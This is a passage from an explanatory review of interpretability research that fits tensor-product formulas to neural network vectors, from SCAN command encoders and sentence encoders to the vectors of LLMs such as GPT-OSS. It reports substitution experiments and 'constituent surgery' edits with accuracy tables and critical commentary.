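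The rules first divide the commands into those with "and", those with "after" and those with neither. Role 30 occurs only with the word "and", and role 17 only in commands that contain "after", usually with "after" itself as its filler. Most of the other roles mark a word's position within its part of the command. For "jump around left after walk thrice", the rules give:

| Word | Position | Role |
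|---|---|---|
| jump | First word before "after" | 11 |
| around | Second-to-last word before "after" | 36 |
| left | Last word before "after" | 8 |
| after | Connecting word | 17 |
| walk | Second-to-last word after "after" | 4 |
| thrice | Last word after "after" | 46 |

The formula for the command's encoding is therefore

h ≈ W(jump ⊗ r₁₁ + around ⊗ r₃₆ + left ⊗ r₈ + after ⊗ r₁₇ + walk ⊗ r₄ + thrice ⊗ r₄₆) + b

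The correct output is WALK three times, followed by TURN-LEFT JUMP four times. Soulos and colleagues suggest how the decoder could produce this output. The presence of role 17 indicates an "after" command, so the decoder has to carry out the second part first. Role 46 contains "thrice" and role 4 contains "walk", which gives the three WALKs. Role 8 contains "left" rather than a number, so the decoder has to carry out the first part only once.

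The researchers' edits to single words usually changed the actions as expected. This is better evidence that the decoder depends on the individual pairs than a good fit to the encodings, which doesn't show that the decoder follows these steps.

The roles are positions such as "last word" rather than functions such as "direction" or "number". Soulos and colleagues point out that only the action word is required in each part of a command. A role for numbers would therefore often be empty, but every part has a last word. If that word is not a number, the part has no number.

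Like the GRU that reverses lists, this one seems to give earlier words new roles as it processes later ones. In the complete command "jump right", "jump" has role 46 and "right" has role 22, but in "jump right twice" they have roles 34 and 2. Soulos and colleagues planned to study these updates.

### The price of less supervision

Some of the 47 rules are strange. For example, the role of "after" can depend on whether the command ends in "around left". In "jump after walk around left", the rules assign role 17 to both "after" and "walk", although the third penalty is meant to prevent such sharing. Soulos and colleagues concede that the full set of rules is not transparent, though each rule is easy to state. They count this in ROLE's favour, because they think no human-made scheme would have approximated such roles well.

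This claim goes further than the evidence. None of the hand-written sequential schemes splits a command at "and" or "after". A scheme that did, and then counted positions within each part, would resemble many of the learned rules. It might have fitted well, and a researcher who knew the task could have thought of it.

Soulos and colleagues also suggest that the convoluted roles might explain why such networks generalize poorly. But some of the complexity could come from ROLE itself. On the encoder with tree positions, ROLE matched the network's accuracy without fully recovering the true roles. Fitting ROLE several times to the same GRU and comparing the resulting rules would help, since only the oddities that come from the network should recur.

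Sharing a role also doesn't show that two words are encoded similarly. Role 46 is assigned to "thrice" in the command worked through above and to "jump" in "jump right", but their encodings may have nothing in common. With 13 words and 16 roles, there are at most 208 word-role pairs, and the fit uses filler vectors of 100 numbers and role vectors of 50. These vectors are large enough for W to map every pair to an unrelated encoding.

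Supervised fits can degenerate in this way too, but with learned roles there is also a risk that a word's role contains information about the other words, because the LSTM reads the whole command. The 50 continuous weights of a soft mixture can hold a lot of this information, and in the extreme case every command could have its own roles. The accuracy of 92.44% with discrete roles is therefore more convincing than the higher figure for soft mixtures. The rules are further evidence that the roles do not identify whole commands, since they predict the roles mostly from positions and connecting words. If the roles did identify whole commands, 47 rules would hardly have been enough to predict them.

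The number of available roles matters too. With too few, ROLE would have to merge positions that the network distinguishes. With many, it can split one position into several roles without penalty, because the penalties limit how often a role occurs within one command but not how many roles ROLE uses across all commands. ROLE used 16 of the 50 available roles, which suggests that 50 were enough, but not that the network distinguishes exactly 16 positions. Soulos and colleagues report results only with 50 available roles.

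Even with ROLE, a low score may mean either that the network has no role-based structure or that ROLE failed to find it. Training can get stuck on a poor set of roles, and Soulos and colleagues warn that results can differ appreciably between runs.

### Back to supervised roles

McCoy and colleagues returned to hand-written roles in their 2026 paper, although the same four researchers had developed ROLE. Like Zhang and McCoy, they wanted to know how networks represent structure, not which structure they represent. They chose tasks with fairly obvious roles, which let them avoid the complications of discovering features without supervision.

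Fixing the roles in advance is a sensible way to test the formula, because a good fit then cannot be due to a flexible module that adapted the roles to the encodings. But failures are again hard to interpret. ROLE would be a natural next step for the GRU that sorts letters, where the best hand-written scheme reached only 93.5%, and for the old networks with two-way decoders.

McCoy and colleagues think a wider range of inputs will probably require unsupervised roles, since nobody can write down in advance the roles for every input to an LLM. The published version of ROLE can't be used for this without changes, because it approximates one vector per input, while a Transformer produces one per token. Soulos and colleagues left Transformers out of their study for this reason.

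Huang and Hahn (2026) use a more recent unsupervised method to search for subspaces of a network's vectors that behave like variables. McCoy and colleagues leave open whether these subspaces are related to roles. They might be, because in the formula all the vectors W(f ⊗ r) for a single role r lie in one subspace, whatever the filler. To establish a tensor product, researchers would also have to work out which words go into each subspace and whether a word's vectors in different subspaces derive from the same filler vector.

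## Sentence encoders and large language models

A network has to encode order somehow to copy digits or carry out SCAN commands. Models trained on ordinary English have less need to do so, because the words of a sentence, in any order, often provide most of the information a task requires. The 2018 paper that introduced the method also tested four such models, and the results were much weaker than with digits.

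### Four sentence encoders

A sentence encoder turns a sentence into a single vector that other programs can use, for example to classify the sentence. McCoy and colleagues analysed four encoders that other researchers had trained:

| Encoder | Design | Training task | Numbers in the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | LSTM, reads in both directions | Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 4,096 |
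| Skip-thought | LSTM | Predicting the sentence before or after | 2,400 |
| SST | Combines words along a tree | Rating the sentiment of film reviews | 25 |
| SPINN | Combines words along a tree | Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 300 |

They fitted the formula with five role schemes, leaving out Wickelroles because an English vocabulary would require too many. For three of the schemes, the table shows the error relative to random vectors and how often a frozen classifier gave the same answer for the fitted vectors as for the originals. The classifier's inference task has three possible answers, so chance is about 33%.

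| Encoder | Error: bag-of-words | Error: left-to-right | Error: tree | Same answer: bag-of-words | Same answer: left-to-right | Same answer: tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 71% | 77% | 77% |
| Skip-thought | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 37% | 37% | 36% |
| SST | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 49% | 48% | 67% |
| SPINN | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 58% | 72% | 76% |

Bag-of-words roles almost never produced a correct list for the networks that copied digits, but here they did nearly as well as ordered roles for InferSent. On three other tasks (sentiment, paraphrase and similarity), ordered roles brought no clear gain for any encoder. McCoy and colleagues conclude that a bag of words approximates these encoders fairly well, with "only marginal improvements" from richer structures. They suggest that the vectors contain a bag of words plus some structural information that is incomplete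 and not always present.

That summary fits InferSent best. No scheme, including bag-of-words, approximates Skip-thought well, and its agreement is barely above chance. For the two tree-based encoders, "marginal" understates the benefit of tree roles on the inference task, where they raise agreement by 18 points over bag-of-words roles, which makes sense because these encoders combine words along a parse tree.

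Some of the shortfall may also come from the fitting. The role vectors had 5 numbers for SPINN, 10 for InferSent and Skip-thought, and 20 for SST. With only 5 or 10 numbers each, the role vectors for the positions in a dozen-word sentence cannot all be linearly independent. McCoy and colleagues found that 40 or 60 numbers worked noticeably worse than 5, 10 or 20, even though longer role vectors should have helped. They do not explain this result.

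They also tested the encoders without fitting anything, using sentence analogies such as

I see now − I see = you know now − you know

With left-to-right roles, both sides reduce to "now" in third place. With right-to-left roles, they do not, because "now" pushes the other words one place further from the end. For each role scheme, McCoy and colleagues built analogies that should hold under it and measured the distance between the two sides. The analogies that only a bag of words predicts had the largest distances for all four encoders, so the encoders are not pure bags of words. For Skip-thought, for example, the distance was 0.51 for these analogies and 0.24 for those that bidirectional roles predict, where 1 is the average distance between vectors in the set.

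The good score for bidirectional analogies is less informative. Bidirectional roles depend on sentence length, so a non-trivial bidirectional analogy needs four sentences of equal length. Such an analogy also holds for left-to-right and right-to-left roles, so an encoder using any of the three schemes should do well on it.

McCoy and colleagues think the encoders' training tasks may explain the weak structure. They point to a 2016 model that ignored word order and still did well at judging whether one sentence follows from another. An encoder trained on this task could discard much of the word order, as the digit-sorting networks did with the order of their digits.

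Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) later applied the method to BERT, a Transformer trained on large amounts of text. LLMs are a better test of the explanation from training, because predicting the next word often requires knowing how the earlier words were arranged.

### The vector at the full stop

The 2026 paper analyses seven LLMs: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. McCoy and colleagues needed models with public weights. From each family's latest release, they chose the largest model that would run on a single GPU.

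Large language models don't compress a sentence into one vector, so McCoy and colleagues had to choose which vector to analyze. They chose the vector of the full stop because it is the first that can depend on the whole sentence. An LLM might also benefit from collecting the sentence's information in one place. The researchers cite Razzhigaev and colleagues (2025), who could reconstruct the preceding text reasonably well from the vectors of punctuation marks. Others had found that such vectors contain information about a sentence's truth or sentiment.

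To check that the full stop's vector really encodes the sentence, McCoy and colleagues trained a reader to write out the sentence from this vector alone. The reader is a Transformer with six layers, and it receives nothing else from the LLM. They trained separate readers for five layers of each LLM, from the first to the last, and for three kinds of text:

| Text | Example | Reader's accuracy on the LLM's own vectors |
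|---|---|---|
| Lists of three to five nouns | lion, trouble, kindness | Typically above 85% |
| Subject-verb-object sentences | The spy helped the poet. | 100% |
| Complex sentences | The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer. | Typically above 50% |

An answer counts as correct only if every word is right and in the right place.

McCoy and colleagues z-scored the vectors before training the readers or fitting the formula. At each position in the vector, they subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values vary. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) had found that a few "rogue dimensions" can dominate an LLM's vectors although they matter little for its behaviour. Suppose one number has a standard deviation of 40 and another 0.5, and the formula's error on each is a tenth of its standard deviation. The squared errors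 are 16 and 0.0025, so fitting would almost entirely reduce the error on the first number. After z-scoring, both squared errors are 0.01.

Z-scoring leaves the formula equally flexible, because W and b could absorb the rescaling, but it changes how much errors in each number count in the fit. Giving every number the same weight is a reasonable default, though it may not match the weight these numbers have in the LLM.

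### Simple sentences and unexplained variance

With bidirectional roles, the fitted vectors for lists worked about as well in the reader as the LLMs' own vectors. Each reader trained on 100,000 lists of three to five nouns, but a vocabulary of 300 nouns allows over two trillion five-noun lists, so the reader could not have memorized the answers.

For subject-verb-object sentences, with subject, verb and object as the roles, the fitted vectors reached 100%. The 80 nouns and 16 verbs make 102,400 possible sentences, and the formula encodes all of them with 176 filler-role pairs and a constant. This test is easier than the one on lists, because the reader had trained on four fifths of all possible sentences.

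The result at the first layer is also less surprising than those at later layers. Attention gives each token a weighted sum of vectors computed from the other tokens, so after one round the full stop's vector is close to a sum with one term per word. Each later layer adds nonlinear operations that could break this pattern, so good fits in the middle of a model are better evidence.

Zhang and McCoy measured how well such a formula fits the vectors, using sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef" with 77 occupations and 5 verbs. R² was at least 0.90 for ModernBERT and the two other sentence models. They also fitted the formula to the full stop's vector in three LLMs (Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B), for which they report only that R² was above 0.60. They suggest that training had not optimized the full stop's vector to represent a sentence.

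Their explanation is plausible, but it doesn't identify what makes up the unexplained variance, which is up to 40% of the total even though the sentences differ only in three words. An LLM computes the same vector for the same sentence each time, apart from tiny rounding differences, so the three words determine all the variation. The formula adds one vector for the subject, one for the verb and one for the object. If the fitting found the best such vectors, the remainder must depend on combinations of words. The vector for "the actor will see the chef" might, for instance, encode how likely that event is or what a text would probably say next, and neither is a sum of separate contributions from "actor", "see" and "chef".

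Both studies use GPT-OSS-20b and OLMo-2-13B. The reader's perfect score on simple sentences therefore shows only that the formula captures enough of such a model's vectors to identify the three words and their roles, not that it captures nearly everything in them.

### Word order beats grammar

The complex sentences were meant to separate position from grammatical function, which always coincide in the simple ones. A small grammar generated them from 80 nouns, 20 verbs and 10 adjectives. Some had two clauses joined by "and", while others had a relative clause, a passive verb, a clause with "that", or a time clause with "when", "before" or "after".

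In the example about the runner and the magician, "runner" has two words before it and nine after, so its bidirectional role is (2, 9). Its syntactic role is the chain of grammatical relations that connects it to the main verb, in this case "subject of the main verb". The syntactic role of "polite" is a longer chain, "adjective of the subject of the main verb". Removing "polite" changes the bidirectional role of "runner" to (1, 9) but doesn't change its syntactic role.

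Bidirectional roles gave a strong approximation in all the models and did substantially better than syntactic roles. This surprised McCoy and colleagues because earlier research, including work with structural probes, had found a lot of syntax in language models. They suspected the reader might be responsible, since its task was to write words in order, so they trained new readers to write a parse of the sentence instead. One version of the parse used brackets to show which words group together, and the other listed each word with its grammatical relation and the words that depend on it. The fitted formulas stayed the same, and bidirectional roles still did best.

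The researchers conclude that the full stop's vector mainly encodes linear order, and that the readers probably learned to parse from it. A reader trained on 200,000 sentences from a small grammar could well learn to do this. Comparing the R² of the two schemes would be a useful check, because R² doesn't depend on a reader.

An LLM can also produce bidirectional roles at a full stop more easily than a recurrent network can, since a recurrent network has to keep updating the roles of what it has stored. By the time an LLM reaches the full stop, it has processed every word, so each word's distance from the end is fixed.

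The finding applies only to these syntactic roles, which come from a parser the researchers wrote. Another grammar might fit better. The finding also covers only one token, and McCoy and colleagues point out that the vectors of other tokens may be more syntactic.

### Better answers from fitted vectors

On complex sentences, the readers were more accurate with the formula's fitted vectors than with the real ones, often by a large margin. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the reader wrote out 71% of sentences correctly from the real vectors and 96% from fitted vectors with bidirectional roles. This result is odd because the reader was trained only on real vectors.

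McCoy and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the LLM's vectors have an imprecise tensor product structure. In their view, the reader learns to rely on this structure and makes mistakes where it is noisy. The formula reproduces the structure without the noise, so the reader makes fewer mistakes.

As a simplified example of how this could work, suppose a single number encodes who helped whom, with 1 for "the spy helped the poet" and −1 for "the poet helped the spy". The number is unchanged in half of all contexts, 1.5 higher in a quarter, and 1.5 lower in the remaining quarter. A reader that checks only whether the number is positive will be wrong a quarter of the time. The best-fitting formula gives exactly 1 or −1, so the same reader is always right when it uses the formula's output, even though the formula has an R² of only 0.47.

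Several details of the experiment support the researchers' interpretation. The formula and the reader were never trained together, so the fitting could not have adapted the vectors to the reader. Both kinds of vector were tested on the same sentences. Syntactic roles also did much worse than bidirectional ones. Smoothing alone therefore does not explain the score of 96%.

However, the "noise" that the formula removes may be meaningful information. In the simplified case, the reader would make the same mistakes whether the added or subtracted 1.5 was random or encoded the topic of the text. An LLM's vectors contain almost no random noise, and the R² values for simple sentences suggest that much of what the vectors encode depends on combinations of words. The LLM may use this information in its later layers, even if it interferes with a reader that only has to write out the sentence.

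The formula also has an unfair advantage because it receives the correct words and positions. Suppose the full stop's vector contains a clear trace of "polite" in most sentences but hardly any in some. The fitting learns the average contribution of "polite" in a given position, and the formula adds it whenever the word appears there, even if the real vector lacks it. The 96% therefore measures how well the reader can decode the average pattern, and does not show that 96% of the real vectors contain the whole sentence in a readable form.

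The 71% is not a limit on what the real vectors contain either. Nikolaou and colleagues' proof implies that different sentences almost surely have different vectors at the full stop, so in principle a perfect reader could identify every sentence. This reader has six layers and learned from 200,000 examples. Training it on far more sentences would help show whether its mistakes come from too little training or from imprecision in the vectors. If its accuracy on real vectors rose to nearly 96%, too little training would be the main cause.

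The result is good evidence that the reader relies on a separate contribution from each word in its position, and that these contributions are stable enough for the formula to recover. It is weaker evidence that the LLM's departures from the formula are flaws in an otherwise symbolic code.

### Replacing the input to GPT-OSS

A newly trained reader can't show what an LLM itself uses. McCoy and colleagues therefore chose one of the seven models, GPT-OSS, and tested whether it could still solve problems when fitted vectors replaced its own. They used six tasks, shown here with simplified examples for the last three:

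| Task | Input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 7 + −6 * 3 | −11 |
| Syllogisms | No polite agents are painters. All gamblers are painters. | No gamblers are polite agents. |
| Code execution | A function that puts Q before a list, applied to S, M, V | Q, S, M, V |
| Passivization | The spy helped the poet. | The poet was helped by the spy. |
| Tense | The spy helped the poet. | The spy helps the poet. |
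| Questions | The spy would help the poet. | Would the spy help the poet? |

The actual problems are harder than they look here. In the syllogism task, GPT-OSS has to choose among four possible conclusions. Each coding problem defines two functions and two lists, and the model must work out which function applies to which list. With its own vectors, GPT-OSS got 76% of syllogisms and 94% of passives right, and scored over 96% on each of the other tasks.

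Every prompt begins with instructions and at least one solved example, which are the same for all problems of a task. Their vectors are also the same, because a token's vector never depends on later tokens, so McCoy and colleagues left them unchanged. They replaced every vector in the rest of the prompt, starting with the first token that can vary, at all 25 layers (counting the initial token vectors, before any processing, as a layer). For "The spy helped the poet.", that makes 150 vectors for the five words and the full stop, plus those for some formatting tokens. GPT-OSS then generated its answer, computing its own vectors only for the new tokens.

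With this many replacements, GPT-OSS no longer processes the problem. The formula supplies the vectors the model would otherwise have computed while reading, and the model attends to them as it writes the answer.

### One word or many in each vector

The researchers had two questions about the roles. One was whether a token's vector encodes only that token or earlier ones as well. The other was whether the roles are general positions or depend on the task. They compared five role schemes, which make different predictions about the vector for "helped" in "The spy helped the poet":

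| Role scheme | Predicted contents of the vector for "helped" |
|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | "The", "spy" and "helped", all with the same role |
| Bidirectional (self) | "helped" as (2, 0) |
| Bidirectional (all) | "The" as (0, 2), "spy" as (1, 1), "helped" as (2, 0) |
| Task-specific (self) | "helped" as verb |
| Task-specific (all) | "The" as the subject's article, "spy" as the subject noun, "helped" as verb, all as they appear in the verb's vector |

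The bidirectional roles count only the words up to the current token, because "helped" cannot depend on "the poet".

In the last scheme, each role combines the position of the word being encoded with the position of the token whose vector encodes it. McCoy and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "The tall poet helped the spy". "Tall" describes the poet, not the spy, so it probably affects the vector for "poet" differently from the vector for "spy". The scheme can represent this difference because "tall" has a different role in each vector. The scheme also resembles attention, in which one token's influence on another depends on both tokens.

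Task-specific (all) did best on every task. Its average accuracy was always within 2.36 percentage points of GPT-OSS's own, with the largest gap in arithmetic. It beat the schemes in which each token encodes only itself, which indicates that the vectors GPT-OSS relies on combine several words. In coding, however, the simpler task-specific (self) scheme also beat the positional one, so using the right kind of role mattered more than including earlier words.

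The formula could easily have failed in this experiment. It has 1,130 task-specific roles for passivization, but each role vector has only 50 numbers, so one word's contributions across these roles must lie in a space of at most 50 of the 2,880 dimensions in GPT-OSS's vectors. A table with an unrelated vector for every word in every role would not fit this restriction. Errors at any of 25 layers could also have made the model's output wrong, whereas the reader of a full stop needed only one good vector.

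Arithmetic may be the hardest task for the formula because it requires calculation. If GPT-OSS multiplies −6 by 3 while processing the prompt, some vector should contain the result, −18. The formula gives each number a contribution that doesn't depend on the values of the others, so it would probably lose most of this result. GPT-OSS would then have to redo the multiplication as it writes the answer. The small gap suggests that it can do this, or that it normally does the calculation only at that stage.

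The syllogisms also test the idea that fitted vectors are cleaner than real ones. GPT-OSS gets about a quarter of the syllogisms wrong, so its accuracy had plenty of room to improve. Yet average accuracy with the fitted vectors stayed within 2.36 points of the model's original accuracy, assuming the reported gap covers differences in both directions. Removing the supposed noise did not help GPT-OSS in the way it helped the reader. This is not decisive, since the model may reason badly even from perfectly clear vectors.

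The success of task-specific roles seems to conflict with the results for full stops, where word order did better than grammar. This may be partly because the second experiment covers all the tokens in the problem, not just the last one. The prompts also differ. A request to turn a sentence into the passive makes its subject and object important, while the earlier sentences came with no task. The conflict is also smaller than it looks, because grammatical roles led only slightly in the three grammar tasks.

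### How far the fits reach

All of these texts come from templates. In the three grammar tasks, every sentence has a subject, a verb and an object, with optional adjectives, prepositional phrases and relative clauses. No noun, verb or adjective occurs twice in a sentence, and every word is a single token for GPT-OSS. The researchers also excluded sentences in which an ambiguous relative clause could have made more than one verb form correct. These restrictions make the roles easy to define, but ordinary text has repeated words, pronouns, idioms and sentences whose structure is open to dispute. It is unclear what the roles should be in such cases, or whether the formula would fit.

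The task-specific roles depend on parsers that McCoy and colleagues wrote using their own knowledge of each domain. Some of these roles include more than a position. In arithmetic, a number's role also includes whether the number is negative and which operators have occurred so far. The formula can represent some interactions between tokens because the parser builds them into the roles. With a poorer parser, the same vectors might appear to follow the formula less closely.

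The full replacement experiment covers only one LLM, GPT-OSS, because it took over 3,000 hours of processor time. The fits to full stops in seven models show that GPT-OSS is not unique in encoding words with their positions, but they do not show that the other six models rely on such vectors when they solve problems.

McCoy and colleagues also fitted each task and each layer separately, so "poet" could have one filler vector in passivization and an unrelated one in question formation. If GPT-OSS has a general way of encoding sentences, a single formula for each layer should work for all three grammar tasks, with the same vectors for the words and roles the tasks share. Testing this would be stricter than the six successful separate fits, and it would need no new tasks or parsers.

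## Editing one constituent of a vector

When a network still gives the right answer from fitted vectors, those vectors must contain enough information to produce it. But the substitution also removes everything the formula missed, so it cannot show which information the network uses from its own vectors. Suppose a network stores the third letter of a list twice, once as a filler-role pair and once in a form that no tensor product can match. Its decoder normally uses the second copy, and uses the pair only if that copy is missing. Fitted vectors lack the second copy, so the decoder would use the pair and substitution accuracy would be perfect, even though the pair normally has no effect on the output.

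Constituent surgery, which Soulos and colleagues introduced in 2020, changes a single pair in the network's own vector. In the example, surgery would change the pair but not the second copy, so the decoder would still write the old letter. If the output does change, the decoder depends on the pair.

### Subtracting one pair and adding another

McCoy and colleagues explain the method with the list Q, M, Z. To turn the Z into a U, they subtract the fitted vector for "Z in third place" from the network's vector and add the fitted vector for "U in third place":

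h(Q, M, Z) − W(f_Z ⊗ r₃) + W(f_U ⊗ r₃) ≈ h(Q, M, U)

Like the additive analogies, this holds exactly only if h follows the formula exactly. Researchers test whether it holds for the network's own vectors by editing one and passing the result to the decoder. If the network copies lists, the decoder should output Q M U, as it would if that list had been the input.

In the earlier example with two-letter lists, the formula gave (2.5, −2) for A A and (3.5, −1) for A B, so changing the second letter from A to B adds (1, 1). Suppose a real network's vector for A A is (2.6, −2.1), which differs from the formula's by (0.1, −0.1). The edit turns it into (3.6, −1.1), which is the formula's vector for A B plus the same difference. Both numbers change because the method does not require a letter to occupy particular places in the vector.

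Any edit of this kind produces the fitted vector for the new input plus the part of the old input's vector that the formula missed. If the fit is nearly perfect, this leftover is close to zero, and surgery adds little to a substitution test. Surgery is more informative when the leftover is large, because any other trace of the old letter remains in the vector and could override the edit.

### How surgery differs from other edits

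In activation patching, researchers copy vectors, or parts of them, from a network's run on one input into its run on another. If one vector encodes each whole list, copying the vector for Q M U into a run on Q M Z would produce Q M U whatever the vector's structure. In steering, researchers add a vector that encourages some behaviour. They often obtain this vector by averaging over examples with the desired property. Surgery takes its vectors from the fitted formula, so the network never has to process Q M U.

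McCoy and colleagues consider distributed alignment search closer to surgery because it too relies on a general analysis of the vector space. But it trains that analysis directly to make edits work, whereas DISCOVER trains the formula only to match the network's vectors. A successful edit with DISCOVER therefore confirms a prediction that the formula was not trained to get right.

### Replacing words in a command

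Surgery was first used on the GRU that turns SCAN commands into actions. In a talk on the method, Soulos and colleagues give an example in which subtracting "jump" from the vector for "jump twice" and adding "run" changes the output from JUMP JUMP to RUN RUN.

In longer commands, replacing one word can change the roles of others. In "jump opposite left twice and walk", the 47 rules that describe ROLE's choices assign "opposite" role 2 and "left" role 4. If "thrice" replaces "twice", the same rules assign "opposite" role 22 and "left" role 2. Changing this one word therefore requires replacing three pairs in the vector. Soulos and colleagues made these extra changes whenever the rules required them.

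They replaced words only with others of the same grammatical category, such as one action with another, and also chained several replacements. Their example starts from "run left twice after jump opposite right thrice". In the table, L and R stand for turning left and right.

| Replacement | Output |
|---|---|
| None | R R JUMP three times, L RUN twice |
| run → look | R R JUMP three times, L LOOK twice |
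| jump → walk | R R WALK three times, L LOOK twice |
| left → right | R R WALK three times, R LOOK twice |
| twice → thrice | R R WALK three times, R LOOK three times |
| opposite → around | R WALK twelve times, R LOOK three times |

Every output is correct. The last vector produces 30 actions, although the GRU's encoder read a command that calls for 13. Soulos and colleagues report high accuracy even for long chains, with a standard deviation below 1% across three runs.

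A long chain of replacements is a harder test than a single one because, as more words change, the leftover from the original command differs more from the command the vector is supposed to encode. The leftover itself stays the same, so errors don't build up from step to step. The chains never replace "and" or "after", because doing so would change many roles at once. They therefore don't test the suggestion that the decoder uses the roles of these two words to decide which part of the command comes first.

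### Letters and full stops

In 2026 McCoy and colleagues edited the vectors of the MLPs, GRUs and bottleneck Transformers that copy, reverse or interleave letters. A network that reverses W X C normally outputs C X W, but it should output D X W after an edit that replaces C with D. With 1,000 edits and bidirectional roles, accuracy was near perfect for all three architectures on all tasks. The researchers left out the standard Transformers because each of those networks' vectors holds only one pair, so an edit would replace the whole vector.

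This success is compatible with the finding by Csordás and colleagues that small GRUs may not keep positions in separate directions. Surgery subtracts a known vector and adds another, which works even if the positions share directions and differ only in scale. Successful surgery therefore can't show which arrangement a GRU uses.

For LLMs, the researchers first edited the vector of the full stop. They replaced one noun in a list of five, or one subject or object in a sentence such as "The spy helped the poet, and the baker called the tutor." In every case, the reader's accuracy on the edited vectors was close to its accuracy on the LLM's own vectors. These edits are a harder test than those on the small networks because the formula probably leaves more of the vector unexplained, as Zhang and McCoy's fits to simpler sentences suggest. If so, much of the old sentence's vector remains after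 the edit, yet the reader writes the new noun. As before, the reader produces the answers, not the LLM.

### Thirty-one kinds of edit in GPT-OSS

The edits to GPT-OSS test the LLM directly. McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit across the six tasks described earlier, with 100 edits of each kind, and the average accuracy was 90.3%. They describe ten kinds in detail:

| Task | Edit | Accuracy |
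|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Change a number | 97.8% |
| Arithmetic | Swap two numbers | 97.8% |
| Code | Change a letter in a list | 99% |
| Code | Change how often a function repeats a list | 100% |
| Code | Call the other function | 95% |
| Code | Apply the function to the other list | 96% |
| Code | Move a letter to the other list | 95.0% |
| Tense | Move an adjective | 98.0% |
| Tense | Move a prepositional phrase | 89.2% |
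| Tense | Move a relative clause | 95.8% |

Some of these edits change the answer a lot. Suppose one function puts Q before a list and another reverses the list. If the list is S, M, V, an edit that replaces the first function's name with the second's should change the answer from Q, S, M, V to V, M, S.

The ten kinds average about 96%. If they are ten of the 31, the other 21 must average about 87%, so the detailed examples are more favourable than the full set.

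### Changing a number

In −2 + 3 * −4, the multiplication comes first, so the answer is −2 − 12 = −14. Changing the 3 to an 8 should give −2 − 32 = −34.

The researchers edit GPT-OSS using task-specific (all) roles, the scheme that did best in the substitution tests. Under this scheme, the 3 appears in its own vector and in the vectors of the multiplication sign, the minus sign, the 4 and the formatting tokens that follow, and it has a different role in each. At each of these tokens, in all 25 layers, the researchers subtract the pair containing the 3 and add the corresponding pair containing an 8. They edit 100 vectors for the four tokens of the expression alone.

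The high accuracy also helps answer the earlier question of when GPT-OSS multiplies. If its vectors for the prompt already contained the product −12, much of that product would survive the edit, because the formula can't fully represent it, and would shift the answer back towards −14. Since this rarely happens, GPT-OSS probably multiplies only when it writes the answer, or at least does not rely on an earlier result.

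### Moving an adjective

The second kind of edit changes a word's role but keeps the word itself. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", "polite" modifies the object. Moving it to the subject should make GPT-OSS respond as if the input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". In the tense task, the right answer would then be "The polite economists stop the tourists."

The edit has to reach words that come before "polite" in the original sentence. In the original, the vector of "economists" has no trace of "polite", which comes later. In the new sentence, "polite" comes first and should leave a trace in every later word. The role scheme predicts these differences:

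| Vector | "Polite" in the original | "Polite" in the new sentence |
|---|---|---|
| economists | Absent | Subject's adjective |
| stopped | Absent | Subject's adjective |
| the (second) | Absent | Subject's adjective |
| polite | Object's adjective | Subject's adjective |
| tourists | Object's adjective | Subject's adjective |

Longer modifiers require more changes. Moving a relative clause changes the role of every word in it, and in one example a verb in the answer also has to change from singular to plural. GPT-OSS made this kind of change correctly in 95.8% of cases, which shows that an edit can affect grammatical agreement as well as word order.

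Some Transformers add a vector for each position to their input, so an edit could work simply by changing that vector. GPT-OSS instead uses RoPE, which takes position into account only when attention compares tokens. The edit to "polite" doesn't change the position used in this comparison, so attention still treats it as the fifth word. The information in the edited vectors must be strong enough to override the word's actual position.

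### Editing only the word itself

McCoy and colleagues repeated their edits but changed only the target word's own vectors, leaving its traces in other words' vectors unchanged. Changing a filler still worked almost as well as before, but changing a role worked much less well. They conclude that GPT-OSS stores a word's identity mostly at the word's own token but spreads information about structure over many tokens.

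This fits the way an LLM writes its answers. To copy the number 8 into its calculation, GPT-OSS can attend to the number's token and ignore information about it in other vectors. To decide which noun "polite" modifies, it may also use the vectors of the nouns. If only the vector of "polite" changes, the vector of "tourists" still encodes that an adjective modifies it, and the vector of "economists" still encodes that none does, so GPT-OSS receives contradictory information. The drop in accuracy shows that some of the other vectors matter, but not which ones. Editing "polite" together with one other word at a time would help identify them.

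### Word order or sentence structure

A role edit might only move a word from one linear position to another. This is a serious possibility, because roles based on linear position fitted GPT-OSS almost as well as grammatical roles in the three grammar tasks. To test it, McCoy and colleagues compared edits that make the same move in linear terms but different moves in structural terms:

- The dancer behind the **popular** tutor recognizes the librarian. → The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the **popular** librarian.
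- The dancer recognizes the **popular** tutor behind the librarian. → The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the **popular** librarian.

In both pairs, "popular" moves from fifth to eighth place. In the first pair, it starts in a phrase that modifies the subject and ends in the object. In the second, it starts in the object and ends in a phrase that modifies the object. The researchers applied each edit to both starting sentences. Either edit should work on either sentence if only linear position matters, but each should work only on the starting sentence from its own pair if only structure matters.

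They did this for two tasks, two kinds of modifier and both directions of movement. In the table, the modifying phrase or clause belongs to the subject in the "subject sentence" and to the object in the "object sentence".

| Task and modifier | Adjective moves | Subject sentence, own edit | Subject sentence, other edit | Object sentence, own edit | Object sentence, other edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
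| Passive, phrase | Later | 100% | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| Passive, phrase | Earlier | 100% | 3% | 94% | 0% |
| Passive, clause | Later | 100% | 0% | 99% | 3% |
| Passive, clause | Earlier | 100% | 53% | 100% | 7% |
| Tense, phrase | Later | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Tense, phrase | Earlier | 100% | 3% | 100% | 7% |
| Tense, clause | Later | 98% | 4% | 100% | 38% |
| Tense, clause | Earlier | 98% | 39% | 100% | 61% |

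Each edit worked on its own sentence at least 94% of the time. In twelve of the sixteen mismatched cases, the edit worked on the other sentence at most 7% of the time. The four exceptions (53%, 38%, 39% and 61%) all involve relative clauses.

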